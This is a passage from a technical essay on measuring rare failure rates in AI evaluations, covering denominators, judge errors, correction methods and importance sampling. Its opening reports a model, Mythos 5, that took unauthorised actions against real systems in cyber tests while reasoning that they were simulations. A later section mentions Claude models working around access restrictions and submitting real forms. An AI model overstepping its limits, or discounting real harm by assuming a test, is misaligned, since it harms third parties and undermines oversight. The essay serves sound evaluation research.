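Testers disagree about whether an action is a failure if the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation. In July, Anthropic called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour misaligned. If only alignment failures counted, the total for the same runs could have gone from about zero to six in six weeks.

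The argument for considering the reasons is that an action that would be harmful in the real world can be harmless in a simulation. For example, a test pilot who crashes a flight simulator hasn't crashed an aircraft. If a developer has told the model that nothing is real, it seems harsh to blame the model for acting on that.

It is hard to establish what a model takes to be real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual pieces of evidence from its incident, and the copies labelled 79% of the pieces as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence that way in about 1% of cases. When researchers paused the run and asked about real-world harm, the model acknowledged it 13% of the time, or 27% if they described the answer as a private note. A failure rate that depended on such answers would change with the wording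 of the question.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In their replications, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

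It seems best to define the failure by the model's action and record its reasoning in a separate column. Reviewers can usually agree on whether a model entered a system without permission, even though they may never agree on what it believed. Developers can still use the recorded reasoning to investigate whether better instructions would have prevented the action.

### People, conversations or messages

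An error rate can depend as much on the unit in the denominator as on which trials are included. After its incident, AISI searched its older tests for similar behaviour. The search covered about 40,000 transcripts, or nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. One failure would be 0.25 bp of the transcripts or about 0.0025 bp of the messages.

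OpenAI published rates for both people and messages in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The company estimated how often ChatGPT conversations show possible signs of a mental-health emergency or of emotional reliance on the chatbot:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (7 bp) | 0.01% (1 bp) |
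| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (15 bp) | 0.05% (5 bp) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (15 bp) | 0.03% (3 bp) |

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one such message in a week is enough to count a person, while all of that person's other messages add to the message total. For psychosis or mania, the share of users (7 bp) is seven times the share of messages (1 bp). If the average user sent 35 messages a week, 1 bp of messages would be 0.0035 messages per user. Dividing that by 0.0007, the share of users who show signs, gives an average of five such messages for each of them.

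The rate also depends on the period it covers. If different people showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, 7 bp a week would add up to about 3.6% of a stable group of users over a year. The yearly share would still be 7 bp if the same people showed signs every week. The share of messages would be the same in both cases. A planner who needs to know how many people might need help therefore needs the yearly share of users, which can't be worked out from the weekly share.

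The suicide figures are also based on different definitions. The share of users covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts. If both used the same definition, they would probably differ by more than a factor of three.

OpenAI described the figures as initial estimates that could change materially as its methods improved. It said these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. The same caution applies to any rate of a few basis points, particularly when software does the labelling.

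These figures measure how often people bring certain problems to ChatGPT, whether it responds well or badly, so none of them is an error rate. The failure rate would be the number of poor responses divided by the number of such conversations. OpenAI separately tested responses in more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated grader found that an updated GPT-5 model met the company's standard 91% of the time, up from 77%. The remaining 9% is 900 bp. It would be wrong to apply that rate to all users who show signs of suicidal intent, since most of their conversations are probably less difficult than the ones OpenAI chose.

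### Refusals of ordinary users

The refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is 0.05%, or 5 bp, the same as the invented developer's rate. The paper describes Anthropic's filters for stopping people from getting dangerous help from its models. Almost all production traffic comes from ordinary users, so the rate mainly measures how often the filters block their requests. It doesn't show how many harmful requests get through.

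Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter refuses 500 requests, including 60 of the harmful ones, and lets the other 40 harmful ones through.

| Result | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All refusals | 500 of 1,000,000 requests | 5 bp |
| Ordinary requests refused | 440 of 999,900 ordinary requests | 4.4 bp |
| Refusals that were mistaken | 440 of 500 refusals | 88% |
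| Harmful requests let through | 40 of 100 harmful requests | 40% |
| Harmful requests let through, per request of any kind | 40 of 1,000,000 requests | 0.4 bp |

If a filter receives one million requests, 100 of them harmful, and misses 40 of the harmful ones, its developer could truthfully report a failure rate of 40% of harmful requests or 0.4 bp of all requests. If harmful requests became ten times as common and the filter caught the same share of them, the first rate would stay at 40% but the second would rise to 4 bp. The rate per harmful request is therefore better for judging the filter, since the rate across all requests also depends on what users send. Counting only refusals as failures would give a perfect rate of zero to a filter that refused nothing and let through all 100 harmful requests.

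Anthropic tested protection against harmful requests differently, by having people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the filters. Hours of effort are a reasonable denominator when attackers keep adapting, but the result can't be added to a refusal rate or converted into one. A developer who wants to show that a filter works needs to publish both measures.

### Narrow and broad definitions

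A narrow definition is easier to apply consistently. Reviewers are unlikely to disagree much about whether a model "gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system", so a second team can repeat the count and a developer can compare this year's figure with last year's. If the definition is "acted inappropriately", reviewers are more likely to disagree, and the rate may rise only because they have become stricter.

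A narrow definition of failure can exclude serious near misses. If AISI had counted only cases that resulted in harm, its rate would have been zero. Yet AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In the most serious case, a volunteer on a software project refused to approve a harmful change. Counting only completed harm would have treated this case as a success for the model, even though the volunteer prevented the harm.

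Milder failures can also be important in themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of behaviour that the company considers much less severe than the four incidents, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around access restrictions. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, gives the example of a Claude model that sent a police department a tip about a homicide. These actions had little effect on the world, according to Anthropic, but a police department might reasonably disagree about whether they belong in the count. Including them would raise the number of affected runs above seven. (The four categories are kinds of behaviour, so they can't simply be added to the seven runs.)

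A broad definition also gives a smaller relative standard error, about 22% for the developer's 20 broad failures compared with 71% for the two narrow ones. The extra precision is useful only if mild and severe failures tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a new version has 12 failures, four of which cost customers money. The broad rate has fallen by 40%, but the narrow rate has doubled. Neither change is statistically convincing with so few failures, but a developer who reported only the broad rate would be hiding the more worrying change.

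Some testers combine all failures into one score, giving severe failures more weight. If completed harm counts 100 times as much as any other failure, the invented log scores 218, and 200 of those points come from two trials. With a weight of 10, the score is 38. The choice of weights determines most of the result, so developers who use different weights can't compare their scores.

A table of outcomes by severity avoids this. Each trial goes in the row for its worst outcome, and each row's rate also counts the trials in the rows above it.

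| Outcome at least this severe | Trials | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed harm | 2 | 5 bp | 0.6 to 18 bp |
| Blocked attempt | 7 | about 18 bp | 7 to 36 bp |
| Wrong answer | 13 | about 33 bp | 17 to 56 bp |
| No useful result | 20 | 50 bp | 31 to 77 bp |

A customer worried about losses can read the top row, and a developer looking for faults can use the second or third. Cumulative rates also limit the effect of disputes about individual trials. For example, a disagreement about whether a filter fully blocked one of the attempts affects only the top row.

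The developer should still state that the table's denominator is all 4,000 trials and that only 400 of them included a request for a change. Before the test, the developer should also define each row and give an example of a borderline case.

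## How labelling errors distort low rates

A table of outcomes is only as accurate as its labels. Reading 4,000 transcripts is tedious, so developers often have a language model label them. Two numbers describe how accurately any judge labels transcripts. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge labels as failures, and specificity is the share of non-failures that it labels as non-failures. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity.

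If the true rate is *p*, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the true failure rate is 5 bp and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. Real failures that the judge catches contribute 4.5 bp to the observed rate, and false alarms contribute almost 50 bp. The observed rate is therefore about 54 bp, nearly 11 times the true rate, and about 92% of the flagged trials are false alarms. In 4,000 trials, the judge would flag about 22, of which about 2 would be real failures.

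The table keeps the true rate at 5 bp and the sensitivity at 90%. False alarms dominate because, at that rate, there are 1,999 non-failures for every failure.

| Specificity | Observed rate | Flags in 4,000 trials | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 104 bp | 42 | 96% |
| 99.5% | 54 bp | 22 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 14 bp | 6 | 69% |
| 99.99% | 5.5 bp | 2 | 18% |
| 100% | 4.5 bp | 2 | 0% |

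Sensitivity hardly affects the observed rate when specificity is 99.5%. If the judge caught only 45% of failures instead of 90%, the observed rate would fall from 54 to 52 bp, a drop that readers would be unlikely to notice.

Overall accuracy is no help either. The judge in the example labels about 99.5% of trials correctly, but a program that labelled every trial a success would score 99.95% without detecting any failures.

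Labelling errors also make it harder to compare systems. If a new version halves the true rate from 10 to 5 bp, the observed rate falls only from 59 to 54 bp. Detecting that fall with 80% power takes roughly 440,000 trials per version, compared with 47,000 if the labels were perfect.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen proposed solving the formula for the true rate:

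*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 22 flags in 4,000 trials, the observed rate is 55 bp and the corrected rate is (55 − 50)/0.895, or 5.6 bp. A few flags more or fewer would change the corrected rate substantially: 25 flags would have given 14 bp, and 18 would have given −5.6 bp. Even if the developer knew the judge's specificity exactly, about 40% of such tests would have 20 flags or fewer, giving a corrected rate of zero or less.

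In practice, the developer also has to estimate the specificity. Suppose people check the judge on 1,000 trials known to be non-failures and find 5 mistakes. The false-alarm rate is then 50 bp, with an exact 95% interval from about 16 to 116 bp. Correcting with the lower end gives an estimated true rate of 43 bp, and correcting with the upper end gives −69 bp. The interval for the false-alarm rate is about 20 times as wide as the rate the developer wants to know.

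Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, and written for failures instead of correct answers, the variance is

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² · *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + *p*² · *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *a*)²

Here *r* is the observed rate in *n* trials, *a* the false-alarm rate measured on *m*₀ known non-failures, and *s* the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ known failures. For the developer, the standard error is about 28 bp. More than three quarters of the variance comes from the 1,000 known non-failures, so running the judge on a million more trials would only reduce the standard error to about 25 bp.

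Lee and colleagues tested their method in simulations with a much worse judge, which correctly labelled 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Ordinary intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But the simulated accuracies were 5 percentage points apart, so the results are of little use for rates of a few basis points. When they applied the correction to real comparisons between chatbots, the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, which may be acceptable for a win rate near 50%.

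Other studies from 2026 have run into the limits of the correction. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often language models recommend products that are not in a shop's catalogue. The correction gave usable results for Amazon products, but for films the estimate of specificity depended on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It made 3 mistakes on 94 pairs known to be different, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%, so a reader who sees only the corrected rate could mistake that zero for a perfect score.

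*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, which happens when the judge is not much better than guessing. At rates of a few basis points, the correction can fail even with a good judge, as it does for the invented developer's judge, which scores 0.895 out of a possible 1 on this measure.

### Whether the judge is worth using

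People would have to check the judge on about 2 million known non-failures to reduce the standard error of its false-alarm rate to half a basis point. They could instead label 200,000 trials themselves and measure the true failure rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

Lee and colleagues calculate when using a judge improves on human labels alone, given a fixed number of human labels and a judge that can label unlimited further trials. By their formula, a judge with 99.5% sensitivity and specificity gives a more precise estimate only if the true rate is above about 51 bp. At low rates, the judge's false-alarm rate must be roughly no higher than the failure rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, improved on human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

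Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine the two kinds of label. People label a random subset of the trials, the judge labels all of them, and the estimate is

judge's rate on all trials + average of (human label − judge's label) on the subset

where a failure counts as 1 and a non-failure as 0. This needs no separate estimate of sensitivity or specificity. But a random subset of 1,000 trials will probably contain about five false alarms and no failures at all, so the second term is again an estimate of the false-alarm rate from five mistakes. At a true rate of 5 bp, its standard error is about 22 bp. The human labels on the same 1,000 trials would give a standard error of 7 bp by themselves, so adding the judge makes the estimate three times *less* precise.

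A refined version called PPI++ prevents this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

human rate on the subset + λ × (judge's rate on all trials − judge's rate on the subset)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight for the developer's judge is about 0.08. With that weight, PPI++ lowers the variance by only about 7% compared with human labels alone, even with unlimited judged trials. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that another recent method, based on the efficient influence function, is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples when labels are pass or fail, so it is unlikely to do much better.

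The methods also differ in what they assume about the human-labelled trials. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if failures are more or less common among those trials than in the test. The Rogan–Gladen correction can handle such a difference, which matters when failures are rare, because a developer usually has to collect known failures deliberately to measure the judge's sensitivity. But it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled trials as in the test. That assumption is hard to satisfy when the failure rate being estimated is only 5 bp, because a change of 5 bp in the false-alarm rate would be just as large.

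### Rechecking the flagged trials

It is usually better to have people recheck every trial that the judge flags, which is called two-stage review. The developer then has to read 22 transcripts instead of 4,000. If the reviewers are reliable, they remove the 20 or so false alarms and keep the two real failures. "2 failures in 4,000 trials" could well be the result of such a review.

If a reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, their false-alarm rates multiply. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms reduces the false-alarm rate from 50 bp to 0.5 bp. The sensitivities multiply as well, so if the reviewer dismisses 10% of real failures, overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. Ideally, reviewers should not see the judge's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people's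 labels towards the judge's.

Two-stage review can't recover failures that the judge never flagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge for AI agents that handle transactions. The judge reported no failures in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. With no flags, there was nothing to recheck, and the Rogan–Gladen correction also gives an estimated failure rate of zero or less. The judge's reported sensitivity is roughly 20%, though this counts types of failure rather than individual failures. If the judge had an independent 20% chance of catching each failure, it would miss all 23 in only about one in 170 such batches, so its misses probably had common causes.

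The developer can look for missed failures by auditing trials that the judge passed. If people read 3,000 unflagged trials and find no failures, then by the rule of three the rate of missed failures could still be as high as about 10 bp, twice the rate in the developer's report. Only 978 unflagged trials would remain, so they could reasonably read those too. In a log of a million trials with the same judge and the same true rate, there would be about 50 missed failures, or 0.5 bp. To show by audit that the missed share is no higher than that, people would have to read 60,000 unflagged trials and find no failures. Searches can also miss part of the record, as Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity runs did.

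Measuring sensitivity directly takes much less work. The developer could give the judge 100 known failures, and if it flags 90, the exact 95% interval for sensitivity is about 82% to 95%. Once a careful recheck has removed the false alarms, the developer can correct for the misses by dividing the confirmed rate by the sensitivity. Two confirmed failures in 4,000, or 5 bp, become 5.6 bp, or between 5.3 and 6.1 bp across that interval. This uncertainty is small compared with the 0.6 to 18 bp that chance allows, but only if the known failures resemble the real ones. If the developer collected them from the judge's own earlier flags, the measured sensitivity would be much too high.

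#### A test against Anthropic's constitution

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tests in two stages how well models follow the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers divided the document into 205 testable rules. In the first stage, an auditing agent called Petri put models under pressure over many turns of conversation. The second stage checked the transcripts that the first had flagged. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first stage flagged 20 of 205 transcripts and the second confirmed 4, so the violation rate is 2.0%, or 200 bp. Counting every flagged transcript as a violation would have given 9.8%.

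The last column of the table treats every unconfirmed flag as a false alarm and every unflagged transcript as free of violations.

| Model | Transcripts | Flagged | Confirmed | Share of flags confirmed | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 205 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 238 | 20 | 7 | 35% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 | 74 | 30 | 41% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 207 | 53 | 31 | 58% | 13% |

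The two models with the fewest violations also have the lowest share of confirmed flags, as the formula predicts. But the false-alarm rate varies between models by a factor of more than four, perhaps because some produce more borderline behaviour. Using the false-alarm rate measured on Sonnet 4 to correct the result for Sonnet 4.6 would give a negative violation rate.

Other Claude models did most of the confirming, so the second stage had errors of its own. The exact confidence interval for 4 in 205 is 0.5% to 4.9%, but it does not account for those errors. The first stage also missed violations. Petri overlooks some failures in single answers, so the researchers searched for those separately. Because the auditor was trying to provoke violations, 200 bp is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary conversations.

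### How accurate model judges are

A specificity of 99.5% is high by the standards of published checks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the tasks against lists of pass-or-fail criteria, and people who had not seen its verdicts then graded a sample. GPT-6.1 Sol matched the human label on 89.9% of the 278 criteria that had an agreed one. The humans confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails.

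On safety criteria they confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes and 10 of its 17 fails. Reweighting the sample to match the full benchmark, where safety criteria pass 94% of the time, gives the judge a sensitivity of only about 50% and a specificity of about 97%. The unweighted sensitivity is higher, at 77% (10 of 13 safety failures), because Koc and colleagues chose the sample partly by the judge's verdict, and it contains a much higher share of fails than the full benchmark. The reweighted figures are rough, since the sensitivity depends on just three missed failures. A specificity of 97% would add about 300 bp of false alarms to any low rate.

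The errors also add up within a task, because a run passes only if it meets every criterion. With eight criteria and a 1% false-alarm rate on each, about 8% of perfect runs would fail if the errors were independent. Koc and colleagues did not have people grade whole tasks, but they had the judge grade the same 40 submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. The judge was also one of the models tested. It finished third, 1.1 percentage points behind the leader, so a slight bias toward its own work could have changed the order of the top models.

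Using a different judge doesn't eliminate labelling errors. In *OmniaBench* (2026), five models graded the same work by AI agents. Overall scores and rankings were fairly stable across graders, but the graders agreed only moderately on whether individual items passed (0.573 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Many such disagreements cancel out in an average over thousands of items, but not in a count of two failures.

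### Wrong answer keys

Benchmarks with fixed answers don't need a model judge, but some of the answers are wrong. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, one wrong answer in the key gives a perfect model an error rate of 10 bp. Asking the questions again doesn't help, because the same correct answer is marked wrong every time. A wrong key can also hide failures, because a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key is marked correct.

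Vendrow and colleagues made cleaned "platinum" versions of existing benchmarks, including GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. According to Kim and colleagues, strong models such as OpenAI's o1 still failed about 0.1% of the time (10 bp) after the label errors had been corrected, so some of the remaining errors on easy benchmarks are the models' own. At 10 bp, though, a handful of bad labels would be enough to double the rate or hide it. A developer who claims 5 bp on a public benchmark should therefore have someone read every failure and check the answer key.

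### When a program can check the result

The problem mostly disappears if a program can decide exactly whether a trial failed. Kim and colleagues could measure rates of a few basis points partly because their arithmetic problems came from templates. The numbers in each problem determine the correct answer, so a program can compare it with the model's. Software can also check whether a list is sorted, a database ends up in the required state or a proof in a formal language is valid.

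The program must be able to read the result. If it accepts only "0.5" and the model writes "one half", it will record a false failure. Such mistakes are at least repeatable, so the developer can read the 22 flagged answers, correct the program and rerun it on all 4,000 stored answers with almost no effort.

The check must also cover the whole definition of failure, though it is tempting to narrow the definition so that a program can check it. In one ShellBench task, an assistant has to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that support its choice. In 531 attempts, models chose the right restaurant 522 times but met all nine criteria only 152 times, mostly because they didn't name the files. A program that compared only the restaurant's name would do so exactly, but would report a failure rate of 1.7% instead of 71%.

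## Estimating rates too low for direct sampling

Even when a program labels the answers, the developer still has to run the trials, and at very low failure rates nearly all of them will pass. Researchers have three main ways to learn more from fewer trials. Importance sampling tests failure-prone cases more often than they occur, then corrects the estimate for this. Splitting methods copy partial outputs that are approaching a failure. Extrapolation uses the riskiest inputs in a small test to predict how risky the worst inputs in a much larger set will be.

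### Importance sampling

Suppose 1% of inputs are risky, such as requests that involve two time zones, and the invented assistant fails on 5% of those and never on the rest. The true failure rate is 1% × 5%, or 5 bp. If the developer can recognise the risky inputs, they can draw half of a 4,000-trial test from them.

| | Direct sampling | Half from the risky 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Risky inputs tested | about 40 | 2,000 |
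| Other inputs tested | about 3,960 | 2,000 |
| Failures, on average | 2 | 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.02 |
| Weighted failures | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated rate | 5 bp | 5 bp |
| Relative standard error | about 71% | about 10% |

Risky inputs are 50 times as common in the second test as in real use, so each failure in it counts as 1/50 of a failure. Both tests give 5 bp on average, but the second estimate is based on 100 failures instead of two. Direct sampling would need 200,000 trials to be as precise.

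In general, the estimate from *n* trials is

(1/*n*) · sum over failures of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

where *P*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in real use and *Q*(*x*) is the probability with which the tester draws it. The estimate is right on average as long as *Q* gives every input that can fail some chance of selection.

A wrong guess about where the risk lies makes the estimate noisier. If the developer took half the sample from 1% of inputs that turned out to contain no failures, the test would produce about one failure, with a weight of 1.98. The relative standard error would be about 100%, which is worse than with direct sampling.

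### Finding the inputs that fail

Developers rarely know in advance which inputs are risky, so Kim and colleagues used a program to find them. They turned nine school mathematics problems into templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers. Each template has roughly 100,000 versions. One asks for the total length of the fish attached to a dolphin, as a percentage of the dolphin's length. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used a majority vote over several answers to decide whether a problem counted as a failure.

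The failures were very unevenly spread. In the three cases Kim and colleagues highlight, a single value in one blank accounted for more than 80% of the failures. The last column of the table is calculated from the number of values each blank can take.

| Model | Problem | Value | Share of failures | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sugar and water in a drink | 1 part water | 86% | 7% |
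| gpt-oss-20b | Coloured juggling balls | The fraction 2/7 | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit from a field | An area of 35 | 81% | 11% |

The mistakes behind these figures were also repetitive. Qwen converted cups to teaspoons without being asked, and Gemini kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

#### The cross-entropy method

Kim and colleagues search for such values with the cross-entropy method, which learns a sampling distribution from the failures it finds:

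1. Make every value in every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems, run the model on them and keep the ones it fails.
3. Weight each failure by *P*/*Q*, so that values already drawn too often don't count for too much.
4. For each blank, calculate the weighted share of failures that contain each value.
5. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been ten rounds.
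7. Mix the result with the original distribution, for example 90% to 10%, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

The fraction 2/7 starts with a probability of about 3%, because there are 31 possible fractions. If 82% of the weighted failures contain it in every round, its probability rises to about 11% after one round and 55% after ten. This gradual change prevents a few chance failures in an early batch from taking over the search. The mixing in step 7 gives every problem some chance of being sampled and limits the weight of any failure to 10, so one unexpected failure can't completely dominate the estimate.

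The method treats the blanks as independent, which works well when one combination of values causes failures but less well when several do. If a model failed on 35 × 43 and on 20 × 17, the program would learn to draw both areas and both multipliers. About half of its draws would be combinations the model handles correctly, such as 35 × 17.

#### How much it saved

Kim and colleagues compared how many problems were needed to get equally narrow intervals with and without the learned distribution. The largest reduction was 156-fold, but it came from one model on one template with 16 answers per problem. The table gives the failure rate and the reduction for three cases.

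| Model and problem | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit from a field | 87 bp, 1.1 times | 13 bp, 2.8 times | 9.5 bp, 156 times |
| Qwen, fish on a dolphin | 15 bp, 3.7 times | 9.0 bp, 6.5 times | 6.1 bp, 16 times |
| Gemini, popcorn | 554 bp, 1.1 times | 337 bp, no saving | 259 bp, no saving |

Voting removes a model's occasional mistakes but not the ones it makes repeatedly. The published statistics imply that, with 16 votes, about 99% of Gemini's failures on the fruit problem had an area of 35, and about 99% had the same yield, one of 60 possible values. Only one problem in 540 has both, and Gemini failed roughly half of those. With four votes, these problems could account for at most 19 bp of the 87 bp failure rate, so knowing about them hardly helped to estimate it.

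Across the 17 model-template combinations that still had failures at the highest number of votes, the median saving was about 4.6 times. That is useful, but a developer should not plan a test around the figure of 156. Kim and colleagues also expect the method to be less effective for single answers, which are what most customers get.

On the dolphin problem, with 16 answers each, gpt-oss-20b had a failure rate of 2.5 bp and Qwen 6.1 bp. The difference is clear, since the 99% intervals extended only about 0.2 bp either side, but it does not mean gpt-oss-20b is more reliable in general. On a problem about placing objects such as eggs on trays, gpt-oss-20b had a failure rate of 16 bp and Qwen had no failures.

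#### Where the search found nothing

Nine of the 27 combinations of model and template, four with gpt-oss-20b and five with Gemini, had no failures with eight answers per problem, so Kim and colleagues left them out of the efficiency results. Qwen's failures on the tray problem also disappeared with eight answers instead of four.

The reported upper bound for these cases is 0.053 bp, which corresponds to a million trials without a failure. But those trials reuse stored answers to about 100,000 problems. If each problem counts as one trial, the bound is about 0.53 bp.

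These exclusions show a limit of the cross-entropy method. When a batch contains no failures, the sampling probabilities don't change, so ordinary sampling has to find the first failure. At a rate of 0.1 bp, ten rounds of 1,000 problems have a 90% chance of containing no failures. The paper's lowest estimate is 1.7 bp, well above the 0.1 bp of the "five nines" in its title.

Kim and colleagues checked their intervals against a billion simulated draws from the original distribution. They could do this because they drew from 16 to 40 stored answers to each problem instead of running the models again. The check is good evidence that the weighting works, but it can't show how well the stored answers represent new ones. They also used the check to help choose which settings to report, and a developer with a new system wouldn't have a billion draws to guide that choice.

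### Making rare outputs more common

A failure can also be rare because a model gives a bad answer to a particular prompt only once in thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

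Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the average weight of those 300 is 0.001. The estimated rate for the original model is then 0.3 × 0.001, or 3 bp. The weights become erratic if the two models differ too much, so Angell and colleagues also blend the models' predictions or let the original model finish answers that the unsafe one began. They chose the settings by using a form of the cross-entropy method on 10% of the prompts.

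One study tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable wording, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An automated judge labelled the answers, and even with a false-alarm rate of 1 bp, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. But the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B. Unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's answers, false alarms probably explain only a small part of the 74%.

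Importance sampling produced estimates that matched those from direct sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating rates of about 1 bp took 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would have about a 5% chance of containing a failure. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because the reference estimates used 10,000 direct samples per prompt. At a rate of 1 bp, 10,000 samples contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time.

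Each estimate applies to one prompt. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate on one wording is weak evidence that another wording will also have a low rate.

Dorman and colleagues bias the output without building a second model. They cut a finished story partway through, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours the unusual property they are studying, such as text that is very hard to read. They then combine runs with different strengths of bias by weighting the samples. The model's own probabilities cancel out of the weights, which depend only on the property and on constants estimated from the runs.

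### Splitting methods

Splitting divides a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose a harmful reply must pass through four stages, and one in ten partial replies passes each one. The failure rate is then (1/10)⁴, or 1 bp. A tester starts 1,000 replies, keeps the 100 or so that pass the first stage, copies each about ten times and lets the copies continue independently. After four stages, the tester multiplies the four pass rates to estimate the failure rate.

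In the ideal case, where all replies at the same stage are equally likely to fail in the end, this takes 4,000 partial runs and gives a relative standard error of about 19%. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 complete replies to reach the same precision. If some replies are much more likely to fail than others, the result depends on which ones the tester happens to copy.

#### Copying partial replies

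*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a splitting method from molecular simulation. At regular checkpoints, the program groups similar partial replies and gives each group about the same number of copies. The copies share the weight of their group. For example, if a group contains one partial reply with a weight of 1/1,000 and the program makes 100 copies, each copy has a weight of 1/100,000. If ten of those copies end in failure, they add 1 bp to the estimate. All the text comes from the original model, and the estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups.

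Good groups make the estimate more precise. Early in a reply, a harm score is based on little text, so Liu and colleagues first group replies by the model's internal activations and switch to the score later. They tested this on a small story-writing model, using the opening of one story. They estimated the rate of toxic endings at 0.124 bp from just over a million direct samples. The best grouping was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the score alone needed about 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling, so splitting with poorly chosen groups can be worse than not splitting.

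The improvement was modest in absolute terms. Even with the best grouping, estimates from separate runs of 14,336 samples averaged 0.129 bp with a standard deviation of 0.20 bp, so a single run gave an unreliable estimate. Liu and colleagues also rank methods by how close their averages over 40 runs came to the reference, with errors from 1% to 73%. But the reference rate of 0.124 bp is based on only 13 toxic stories in about a million samples, so it has a relative standard error of 28%. Differences of a few percentage points between methods therefore mean little.

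They also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per method and 10,000 direct samples as the reference. In the three categories they highlight, splitting with activations gave estimates closer to the reference than the method of Angell and colleagues did. For the two categories with rates above 250 bp, 1,024 direct samples would have been about as precise as splitting. For the third, with a rate of 25 bp, estimates from splitting varied less than half as much between runs as those from direct sampling would have.

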